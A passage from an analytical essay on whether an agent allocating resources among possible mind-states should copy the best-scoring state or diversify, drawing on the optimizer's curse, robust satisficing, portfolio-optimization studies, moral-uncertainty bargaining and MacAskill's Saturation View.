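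The best reply to the objection is that additivity and risk neutrality are different claims. Additivity determines how good each possible total is, but not how to weigh a chance of a very bad total against a chance of a very good one. An agent can therefore count every copy equally and still give extra weight to the worst cases. This shows that a cautious agent can be consistent, but it doesn't show that an impartial agent ought to be cautious. Anyone who recommends splitting on these grounds has to defend a particular attitude to risk, and the optimizer's curse doesn't supply one.

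Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution on which the expected value of humanity's future is undefined. If so, an impartial, additive, risk-neutral view that relies on expected value alone never ranks any real option above another. One of Wilkinson's examples is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

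That would undermine the case for copying, but it wouldn't make splitting safer. The average of several independent Cauchy quantities with the same spread is exactly as spread out as one of them, so an even split among a hundred such states would leave the agent just as uncertain as copying one.

### Meeting a minimum under the widest range of errors

Ben-Haim suggests another kind of caution, for people who don't trust any prior. He questions where the probability distributions in Smith and Winkler's remedy would come from. In his alternative, robust satisficing, the agent first decides on the smallest result it would accept. It then chooses the allocation that would still deliver that minimum under the widest range of errors.

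Let r be the list of shares (the w_i above), Ṽ the list of estimates and q_c the minimum acceptable value per unit. In this method s_i is a rough measure of how wrong estimate i might be. Suppose that each true value could lie anywhere within h·s_i of its estimate, where the agent doesn't know h. In the worst case every state is worth Ṽ_i − h·s_i, and the allocation delivers r·Ṽ − h(r·s) per unit. (The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results.) The robustness of the allocation is the largest h for which the worst case still meets the minimum:

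ĥ = (r·Ṽ − q_c)/(r·s),

or zero if this is negative. An agent that insists on getting everything its estimates promise has a robustness of zero.

Under this rule, copying the state with the highest ratio is at least as robust as any mixture. Because the shares add up to one, a mixture's ratio is a weighted average of the ratios for the individual states, (Ṽ_i − q_c)/s_i, with weights r_i s_i/(r·s), so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

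The rule may, however, choose a different state. In the earlier comparison, a familiar life scored 2 with noise of 0.5 and an unfamiliar mind scored 6 with noise of 3. If the agent requires at least 1 per unit, the familiar life has a robustness of 2.00, the unfamiliar mind 1.67 and an even split 1.71, so the agent copies the familiar life. If it requires more than 1.2, the order reverses because the familiar life's score is too close to the minimum. When all the estimates are equally uncertain, the highest one is the most robust whatever the minimum, so the robust agent copies the same state as an agent that ignores error.

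These results depend on allowing every error to be bad at once. Ben-Haim also lists an ellipsoidal set of errors, which limits their combined size. In the simplest case,

Σ ((μ_i − Ṽ_i)/s_i)² ≤ h².

If one estimate is wrong by the full h·s_i, all the others must be exactly right. The worst case then lowers the result by h·√(Σ r_i²s_i²), and the robustness is

ĥ = (r·Ṽ − q_c)/√(Σ r_i²s_i²).

The denominator is the standard deviation for independent errors, and it falls when the agent splits between states. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the best shares are proportional to (Ṽ_i − q_c)/s_i² for every state above the minimum. A mixture is therefore more robust than copying one state whenever the runner-up is also above the minimum.

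If the agent in the ten-candidate example uses its posterior means as estimates and requires only a non-negative total, it divides its resources among the top five states in shares of 42, 27, 18, 10 and 3 per cent. Compared with copying only the winner, this raises robustness from 1.54 to 1.99. If the errors are normal, the chance of a negative total falls from about 6 to 2 per cent, and the expected total falls from 1,090 to about 760. If the agent instead requires at least 0.8 per unit, only the winner's estimate exceeds that minimum, so the agent copies only the winner.

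Whether to copy or split depends on which errors the agent thinks can happen together. The ellipsoid suits independent misjudgements of different states, while the first set suits a faulty theory of welfare that might overrate all of them. Ben-Haim proves that under certain conditions the most robust allocation is also the most likely to meet the minimum. In his example with a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the result is proportional to r·s. This is wrong for independent errors, because standard deviations add up only when the errors are perfectly correlated.

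A result from finance also depends on whether all the errors can be bad at once. According to *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026), a 2012 proof showed that the robust portfolio approaches equal shares as the investor's uncertainty about the probabilities grows without limit. The ellipsoid gives the same answer when h is very large and the s_i are equal, because the best worst case then depends mostly on making √(Σ r_i²s_i²) small, which an even split does. But if all the errors can be bad at once, the worst case is lower by h·s for every allocation, so the agent copies the top state however large h is.

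Robust satisficing doesn't remove the optimizer's curse either. An agent that used raw scores in the ten-candidate example would give the winner a robustness of 2.18, which suggests a 1.5 per cent chance of a negative total. The real chance at those scores is about 6 per cent. To get the right figure, the agent would have to shrink the winner's score, which requires a prior.

### Optimized portfolios against equal weighting

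For decades, investors have chosen among options using noisy estimates, and they can check the results. The standard method, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952, is to find the portfolio with the best trade-off between expected return and variance. In practice, investors estimate both from past returns.

Michaud (1989) argues in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* that the main problem with mean-variance portfolio optimization is its tendency to maximize the effects of errors in its inputs. Without constraints, it can do worse than putting the same amount into every asset. The textbook chapter *Error Maximization* explains that an optimizer puts too much into assets whose returns the investor has overestimated and whose risks the investor has underestimated. Adding more assets usually makes this worse.

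DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, a draft of their later study, give an extreme example. Two assets both have an expected return of 8 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, with a correlation of 0.99, so the best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent, the optimizer recommends putting 635 per cent of the money into the first asset and −535 per cent into the second. (A negative holding means borrowing the asset and selling it.)

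Shrinkage was an early remedy. Jorion (1986), in *Bayes-Stein Estimation for Portfolio Analysis*, proposed pulling the estimated returns towards a common value and reported significant gains in simulations. In the version that the textbook section *Prior Information* gives, the fraction of each gap that the rule removes is

(K + 2)/(K + 2 + D),

where K is the number of assets and D measures how far the estimates lie from the common value, compared with their noise. If ten assets really have the same expected return, D averages about 9, and the rule removes only a little more than half of differences that are entirely noise.

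The best-known test, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009), compared 14 models of portfolio choice with equal weighting on seven datasets of monthly returns. It compared their Sharpe ratios (the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation), certainty equivalents (the risk-free return an investor would accept instead) and turnover (the amount of trading a rule requires). No model was consistently better than equal weighting on any of these measures.

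The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios from the 2006 draft for three of the datasets. The first column of figures comes from an optimizer given data for the whole period in advance, and the second from one given only the preceding 120 months.

| Dataset | Optimized with hindsight | Optimized on past data | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the S&P 500 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International share indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
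| Portfolios by company size and value, with four market factors | 0.54 | −0.00 | 0.18 |

With perfect estimates, optimizing would have done much better than equal weighting in all three, but the noise more than wiped out that advantage. In the draft, Jorion's shrinkage rule beat equal weighting on only one dataset, and the difference was not statistically significant. According to DeMiguel and colleagues, the rule did poorly because it still relied too much on the estimated returns. Portfolios that ignored the estimated returns and only minimized variance did better than the standard optimizer.

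They also calculated how much data the standard optimizer would need to outperform equal weighting. With figures typical of American shares, it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derived nearly the same numbers from theory, 3,205 and 6,410 months, by assuming that equal weighting achieves 85 per cent of the best possible Sharpe ratio. They also proved that if a single common factor drives all returns and the other risks average out, equal weighting approaches the true optimum as the number of assets grows.

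### Later work on the comparison

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, attribute the poor performance of optimized portfolios to their inputs. Expected returns estimated from short, recent samples are often implausible, and they found that optimized portfolios usually beat equal weighting when the estimates came from longer samples or from simple but plausible assumptions. Michaud (2019), in *Comment on*, disputed a similar defence that Kritzman had made in a 2006 article. He simulated that article's example of eight countries' shares with 60 months of data. The optimized portfolios had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.30, against 0.35 for equal weighting and 0.37 for the true optimum.

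A replication with data up to 2023 supports parts of both positions. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, again found no rule that systematically beat equal weighting. But rules had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than equal weighting in 19 cases, up from 5 in the original study, and a significantly higher certainty equivalent in 12, up from 2. They think the greater volatility of recent markets is the likely reason. The 19 cases come from 72 comparisons at the 10 per cent level, where chance alone would produce about seven.

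More data also helped. On the industry portfolios, the standard optimizer's Sharpe ratio was 0.06 with the latest 120 months of data and 0.39 with all available past data, compared with 0.22 for equal weighting. This large improvement required far fewer than 3,000 months of data, but it did not appear in every dataset.

A rule may seem to beat equal weighting only because its inventors tried it on a few favourable datasets. To avoid this selection bias, Li compared equal weighting with 13 rules that were supposed to beat it, using many datasets as well as one popular set of portfolios.

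Combining the two methods is more promising. Yuan and Zhou found that a mixture of equal weighting and an estimated portfolio beats equal weighting alone when there are few assets relative to the months of data. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on forecasts of American share returns, using the data to set how far to move towards equal weights. At a one-month horizon, the mixture could beat the historical average even when neither equal weights nor optimized weights did so alone. At one or two years, optimized weights did best.

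Feng and colleagues also show that equal weights give the lowest variance exactly when every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum. The ten-candidate example meets this condition because its errors are independent and equally large. Yet splitting evenly among all ten states yields nothing on average. Minimizing variance is a good goal only if the options have similar expected values.

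### How states differ from assets

Equal weighting does well largely because expected returns are hard to tell apart. If an asset has an annual volatility of 20 per cent, ten years of data give its average return only to within about 6 percentage points, when the return itself may be 8 per cent. Estimating it to within 1 point would take 400 years of data. Investors also bid up the price of an asset that looks unusually good, which lowers its future return and keeps the real differences small. No such market narrows the differences between possible minds. If Forethought is right that a few states are far better than almost all the others, equal weighting would waste most of the resources.

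An investor who knew the exact expected return and variance of every share would still diversify, because next month's returns would still be uncertain. But an agent that knew every μ_i would face only accidents that affect individual copies, which average out within a single state.

When an investor shrinks the estimated returns, the best asset's lead gets smaller but the month-to-month risk stays the same, so a cautious investor should diversify more. But for the copying agent, shrinkage reduces the lead and the uncertainty by the same factor, which is why B dropped out of the agent's condition for splitting.

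The extreme results in finance come partly from negative holdings, which let an optimizer bet several times the investor's wealth on a tiny difference. The copying agent can't make a negative number of copies, so at worst it puts all its resources into the wrong state. Even then, it loses nothing if the two candidates are really as similar as the two assets in the example.

We can't use the portfolio studies to decide whether a risk-neutral agent should split, because they measure performance by the Sharpe ratio and the certainty equivalent, which both penalize spread. Diversifying can therefore improve a rule's score even if it lowers the average return. The studies are good evidence that noisy estimates can make a sophisticated optimizer worse than a simple rule for someone who already wants to avoid risk.

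## Hedging between theories of value, and valuing variety itself

Some people want a varied future because they are unsure what is valuable and would rather not bet everything on one answer. Others think the thousandth copy of a state is worth less than the first, even when they are certain of the state's value. Both groups favour splitting resources among different states. Suppose an agent learned for certain what a copy of the top-scoring state is worth, and that no other state is worth more. If it had split only to hedge against error, it would now copy that state everywhere, whereas an agent that discounts duplicates would still split. The optimizer's curse concerns errors in estimates, so it is relevant only to hedging.

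### Averaging over moral theories

The most popular rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is right is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. An action's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons for it according to that theory. The rule averages an action's choiceworthiness across theories, weighting each theory by the probability the decision maker gives it.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, apply the rule to Jane, who is giving away her fortune. Jane has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming pills for distant children does five times as much good as a dollar spent on local soup kitchens. She has 40 per cent credence in a theory on which the soup kitchens do five times as much good. If she gives d per cent of her money to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, the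 expected choiceworthiness is

0.6·(5d + (100 − d)) + 0.4·(d + 5(100 − d)) = 260 + 0.8d.

This rises with d, so Jane should give everything to deworming, which scores 340. Splitting the money 60 to 40, to match her credences, scores 308. The best choice is again a corner solution because each theory's score is linear in the shares, and so is any average of those scores. If the charities were states and the theories were theories of welfare, each state would have a single expected value, and the agent would copy the state with the highest.

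The calculation assumes that a score of five represents the same amount of value under both theories, but neither theory includes a way to convert between the two scales. If one unit on the second theory's scale were worth more than 1.5 units on the first's, Jane should give everything to the soup kitchens instead.

*Against Moral Hedging* (Nissan-Rozen, 2015) presents a counterexample to maximizing expected moral value and to a larger family of rules. Nissan-Rozen suggests that maximizing expected moral value fails because it wrongly assumes that moral value can be meaningfully compared between theories. Despite its title, the paper argues against this averaging rule, which would have Jane give everything to one charity, and not against dividing resources by credence. If this explanation is right, an agent torn between theories has no overall expected value to maximize. That removes one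 argument for copying a single state, but it doesn't show that the agent should divide its resources.

### A market among theories

Kaczmarek and colleagues think Jane should divide her money in proportion to her credences. Some large donors already do something similar. Open Philanthropy, which made grants on behalf of the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, called its version "worldview diversification".

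To justify the practice, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose the Moral Marketplace Theory. The decision maker imagines a representative for each moral theory and divides the resources among them in proportion to her credence in each theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another, but they sign a contract only if they prefer it to spending alone. Jane's two representatives have nothing to offer each other, so she gives 60 per cent to deworming and 40 per cent to soup kitchens.

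In another example, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people wrongs them. One representative would fund a fertility programme and the other a contraception programme, and the two would cancel out. Both representatives see some good in malaria nets. Let f, c and m be the shares of Jane's money that go to fertility, contraception and nets. The two theories score the result as

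10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

If each representative spends its half alone, both scores are zero. Kaczmarek and colleagues choose among possible contracts using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the representatives' gains over what they would get without a contract. Spending everything on nets gives each representative a gain of 3, and the product, 9, is the highest possible. Jane should therefore put all her money into nets, even though neither theory ranks them first.

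The copying agent could reach a similar bargain. Suppose it has Jane's credences, that state A is worth 5 per unit under the first theory and 1 under the second, and that state B is worth 1 and 5. Without a contract, the agent puts 60 per cent of its resources into A and 40 per cent into B. Then add a state C that is worth 3.5 under both theories. Under the averaging rule, the agent copies only C, because C's expected value is 3.5 and A's is 3.4. Under the Nash solution, it puts about 85 per cent into C and 15 per cent into A. So a method designed to justify splitting can still put most of the resources into one state if that state is fairly good under both theories.

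The marketplace needs no exchange rate between theories. If someone multiplies all of one theory's scores by ten, every product of gains grows tenfold, and the same contract is still chosen. This also protects against fanaticism, in which a theory with a tiny credence dominates a decision because its stakes are enormous. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who is almost sure that malaria nets are best but has a very small credence in a religion on which converting people saves them from eternal damnation. With large enough stakes, the averaging rule sends all the money to the missionaries, while the marketplace gives them only a very small share. Similarly, a donor with a little credence in a very demanding theory need not give away nearly everything.

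The limit on fanaticism helps an agent that selects on high scores, because under the averaging rule the theory with the largest numbers can determine every choice, and those numbers may be mistakes. With fixed shares, such a mistake affects only that theory's share of the resources. But each representative still uses its share on the state that scores highest under its theory, so the optimizer's curse applies within every share. If the agent is sure of its theory of welfare and unsure only of its measurements, it has only one representative, which copies a single state.

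### Objections to the marketplace

Hedging is harder when a choice is indivisible, as many moral choices are. Someone with 10 per cent credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others can't push a tenth of him. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider holding a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals its credence. The theories' representatives could still sign contracts before the draw. If that left a 10 per cent chance of pushing the man, the decision maker could either accept the draw or take the more probable action. One of the three finds randomizing plausible in such a case, and another finds it wildly unattractive. The copying agent can avoid this problem because it can divide its resources.

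Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, raise a problem that does affect the bargaining approach. A bargain depends on what each party would get without one, but theories don't literally bargain, so no fact settles what would happen if they failed to agree. The fallback could be the worst result for each theory, a random choice of theory, or doing nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues choose proportional shares as the fallback, and that choice produces the proportional split. Their method shows that the split can be part of a coherent general theory, but it can't persuade someone who doubts that credences should entitle theories to resources.

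The result can also depend on how someone groups their choices. In a case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund homeless support or work against human extinction. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory, on which the funding decision matters much more, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing matters much more. If she treats the two as one decision, she follows each theory on the choice it ranks as more important. If she treats them separately, each is settled by a coin toss. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny should consider the plans she can decide on now, which include all four combinations. The dependence on grouping is less of a problem for an agent that commits everything at once, since it faces only one decision.

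In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of the averaging rule. In the published 2024 version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they concluded that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

The marketplace counts as hedging under the certainty test, because if Jane learned that the first theory was right, its representative would own her whole fortune and spend it all on deworming.

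### Value that saturates

On the Saturation View, which MacAskill set out for Forethought, variety is valuable even when nobody is uncertain. Imagine a map on which every point is a possible type of experience and similar types lie close together. Each experience adds its welfare to its own point and, more weakly, to the points nearby. The total at a point s is its intensity, I(s). A saturation function, φ, turns intensity into a level of illumination that rises ever more slowly and never exceeds 1. The value of a world is then

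∫ C(s)·φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s)·φ(I⁻(s)) ds,

where I⁺ and I⁻ are the intensities of positive and negative welfare and C(s) sets how much value is available around each point. The integrals add up the contributions from the whole map. Because C has a finite total, there is a limit to how good or bad a world can be.

A case with only two types, A and B, shows how this affects copying. Each copy of A has a welfare of 10 and each copy of B a welfare of 9, and the types are so different that the welfare of one doesn't affect what the other contributes. A type with total welfare W contributes W/(W + 100,000), so it is half saturated when W reaches 100,000.

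| Units of resources | Best share for A | Value from copying A | Value from the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 76% | 0.091 | 0.092 |
| 10,000 | 51% | 0.500 | 0.644 |
| 100,000 | 49% | 0.909 | 1.652 |

The agent knows both welfare levels exactly, so it isn't hedging. It should start making copies of B after about 541 copies of A, when another copy of A would add less value than the first copy of B. With 100,000 units, copying only A loses 45 per cent of the attainable value. A's share falls slightly below half because each copy of A has more welfare, so type A saturates after fewer copies.

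An agent can't get around this by making trivial changes to each copy. If B differed from A only in the shade of a background colour, it would sit at almost the same point on the map and saturate along with A. MacAskill contrasts this with the idea that two identical blissful experiences are one experience. If that were true, an exact copy would add nothing, but a copy with one altered shade would add its full value, so the best future might contain vast numbers of nearly identical lives. On the Saturation View, the second copy adds almost as much as the first, with or without the altered shade.

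The table also shows that much depends on how quickly types saturate. MacAskill favours "soft saturation", in which value stays nearly proportional to welfare until there are very many similar experiences. One of his suggested functions is x/(1 + x^k)^(1/k). When k is 10, it departs from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000 at half its maximum. He mentions that a type might need trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to reach half its maximum value. An agent that could make far fewer copies than that would still put nearly all its resources into the best state unless others were almost as good. The Saturation View therefore can't determine how varied a particular future should be without specifying where the curve bends, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that.

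### Whether the intuition is hedging in disguise

MacAskill finds Homogeneity, the world of identical excellent lives, worse than Variety. He considers whether people might prefer a varied world only because they are unsure what is valuable, and he grants that uncertainty sometimes justifies hedging. He also grants that variety is often useful, for instance because it helps people explore and learn, but his judgment stays the same after allowing for both.

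The comparison fixes how well off everyone is, so uncertainty about welfare can't be a reason for preferring Variety in that case. Uncertainty might still explain the intuition if people can't fully imagine being certain. MacAskill therefore offers other cases. In one, a moment of love or creative insight is far more wonderful than anything in human history, but another moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources. The world repeats the better moment almost endlessly, and the other never happens. He feels this as a tremendous loss. He also points out that the first person to reach the South Pole seems to have achieved more than the thousandth, and that Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than its replicas.

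MacAskill argues mainly from choices within a single life. Most people offered an extremely long life would probably choose many different wonderful experiences over endlessly repeating the single best one, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. If variety matters within a life, he argues, it should have at least some weight across lives.

One reader of Forethought's summary on the EA Forum replied that nobody can imagine repetition without boredom, because nothing in human experience resembles it. The stipulated welfare levels already include any harm from sameness, so on this view, anyone who also counts variety separately is double-counting. Another reader, responding to the follow-up by Forethought's MacAskill, said that if they had to choose between two experiences with no memory of having had either, they would take the better one every time. These replies weaken the argument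 from a single life, since memory and anticipation connect the parts of one life but don't connect strangers in the same way. But they don't refute someone who still prefers Variety after thinking the stipulations through.

### Who benefits from variety

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks Homogeneity is obviously better than Variety. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, he pointed out that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes a particular person's life worse without making anyone else's better, so nobody could justify the change to that person by pointing to someone who gains. The objection relies on the Pareto principle, which MacAskill has to give up in its general form. He keeps a restricted version, on which raising someone's welfare always improves the world if the types of experience stay the same.

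MacAskill, of Forethought, gave two answers. The first is that the value of variety concerns the pattern of the whole world, and that strict Pareto would also rule out any value in nature, art or knowledge beyond what they do for people. This shows that many views besides the Saturation View conflict with strict Pareto, but it gives someone who finds the principle compelling no reason to reject it.

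The second answer returns to the case of a single life. A person who chooses a varied life will have some moments that fall short of the best available experience, but that is no legitimate objection to the choice, because the life as a whole is richer. If the boundaries between people don't matter morally, the same should hold for a whole population. But a varied population may contain nobody who lives through the variety, as the person with a varied life does. The answer will persuade only those who already regard separate people as something like parts of one life.

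Other critics try to explain the appeal of variety through welfare itself. The newsletter reader who objected that copied people's relationships would be illusions added that Homogeneity would still be worse than Variety if people knew the truth. People who knew that everyone around them was a duplicate would live in a duller world with less interesting company, and would probably be less happy than the average person in Variety. On this account, sameness lowers μ, the value of each copy, and the agent can keep its additive objective. The reply that an agent could copy whole communities still applies. A critic who cares about variety only for its effects on welfare would have no further objection to a universe of identical, internally varied Earths, whereas on the Saturation View the value of those Earths would eventually saturate too.

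The view also makes the value of a life depend on lives elsewhere. If distant aliens already have enough experiences like ours, ours add almost nothing, and we have no way to check whether they do. MacAskill replies that the effect is negligible in ordinary cases, because each experience illuminates only a tiny part of the map and saturation takes enormous numbers. This reply does not cover an agent that fills galaxies with copies.

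The same feature is more troubling for suffering. Suppose the agent's estimate was badly wrong and the state it copied has a welfare of −10. With the function from the two-type example, 10,000 copies have a value of −0.5 and 100,000 copies −0.91, so ten times as much suffering counts as less than twice as bad. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view. He also considers letting suffering add up without limit while happiness saturates. An agent with that objective would have to be far more careful about copying a state that might be bad, but even a minuscule chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome could dominate its decisions.

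### Diminishing returns and the optimizer's curse

Diminishing returns can be enough to make an agent prefer a mixture, even if value has no ceiling, as in a variation on Armstrong's robot. In the original, every turn on the left square was worth the same, and the robot stayed there forever. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why value couldn't grow like a logarithm, ever more slowly but without limit. MacAskill needs the ceiling for other purposes, such as blocking fanaticism.

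In the variation, once the robot has spent n turns on a square, another turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1) under the goal that favours that square. The reward falls slowly, to about 0.13 after 1,000 turns and 0.07 after a million. Armstrong adds a small chance on each turn that the experiment ends. As long as both goals have some probability of being right, the best policy visits both squares infinitely often. If the robot stayed on the left, the reward there would keep shrinking towards zero while the reward available on the right stayed the same, so eventually the trip would be worthwhile.

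Because returns diminish so gently, the robot keeps visiting both squares forever but spends little of its time on the less likely goal. If the left goal has a probability of 60 per cent, and we ignore travel time and the chance of an early end, the robot does best by spending about 7 per cent of 1,000 turns on the right square, but only 0.7 per cent of a million turns.

The certainty test gives a different result here than for the Saturation View. If the robot learned that the left goal was correct, it would stay on the left forever despite the falling rewards, because turns on the right would be worth nothing. The robot alternates only because it is uncertain and each goal has diminishing returns. Under the Saturation View, the agent knows that A and B are both valuable and still makes both.

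Diminishing returns shrink the optimizer's curse but don't remove it, because the agent still favours states whose scores are too high. Suppose ten states are each worth 10, the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 2, and the agent has 1,000 units of resources. With an additive objective, it uses all of them to copy the top scorer, expects about 13,100 and gets 10,000. If the value of n copies instead grows with the square root of n, the division that looks best gives each state a share proportional to the square of its score, so the top scorer receives only about a sixth of the resources. The agent then expects about 1,018 and gets about 982, so the overestimate falls from 24 per cent of the forecast to 3.5 per cent.

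The numbers differ under the Saturation View because noise in the welfare estimates passes through φ. Since φ flattens as welfare rises, an overestimate adds less to the forecast than an equal underestimate removes, which can offset some or all of the effect of selection. The agent also loses less if it is wrong about one type. With 100,000 units in the two-type example, if A's welfare is 5 instead of 10, its contribution falls only from 0.83 to 0.71. If A were worthless, the agent would still have the value of B, about half of what it expected.

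However, the agent must estimate the map as well as the welfare of each state. MacAskill allows people to choose the distances between types to fit their considered moral judgements. To avoid the conclusion that enough lives barely worth living would be better than any number of excellent ones, he assumes that barely good experiences can illuminate only a limited part of the map. A reader of Forethought's summary called that assumption an ad hoc patch. Errors in the map also give an optimizer something new to exploit. If the map places some nearly identical minds that take few resources to create far apart, an agent searching for the most valuable mixture will tend to find them and fill the world with what is really one state.
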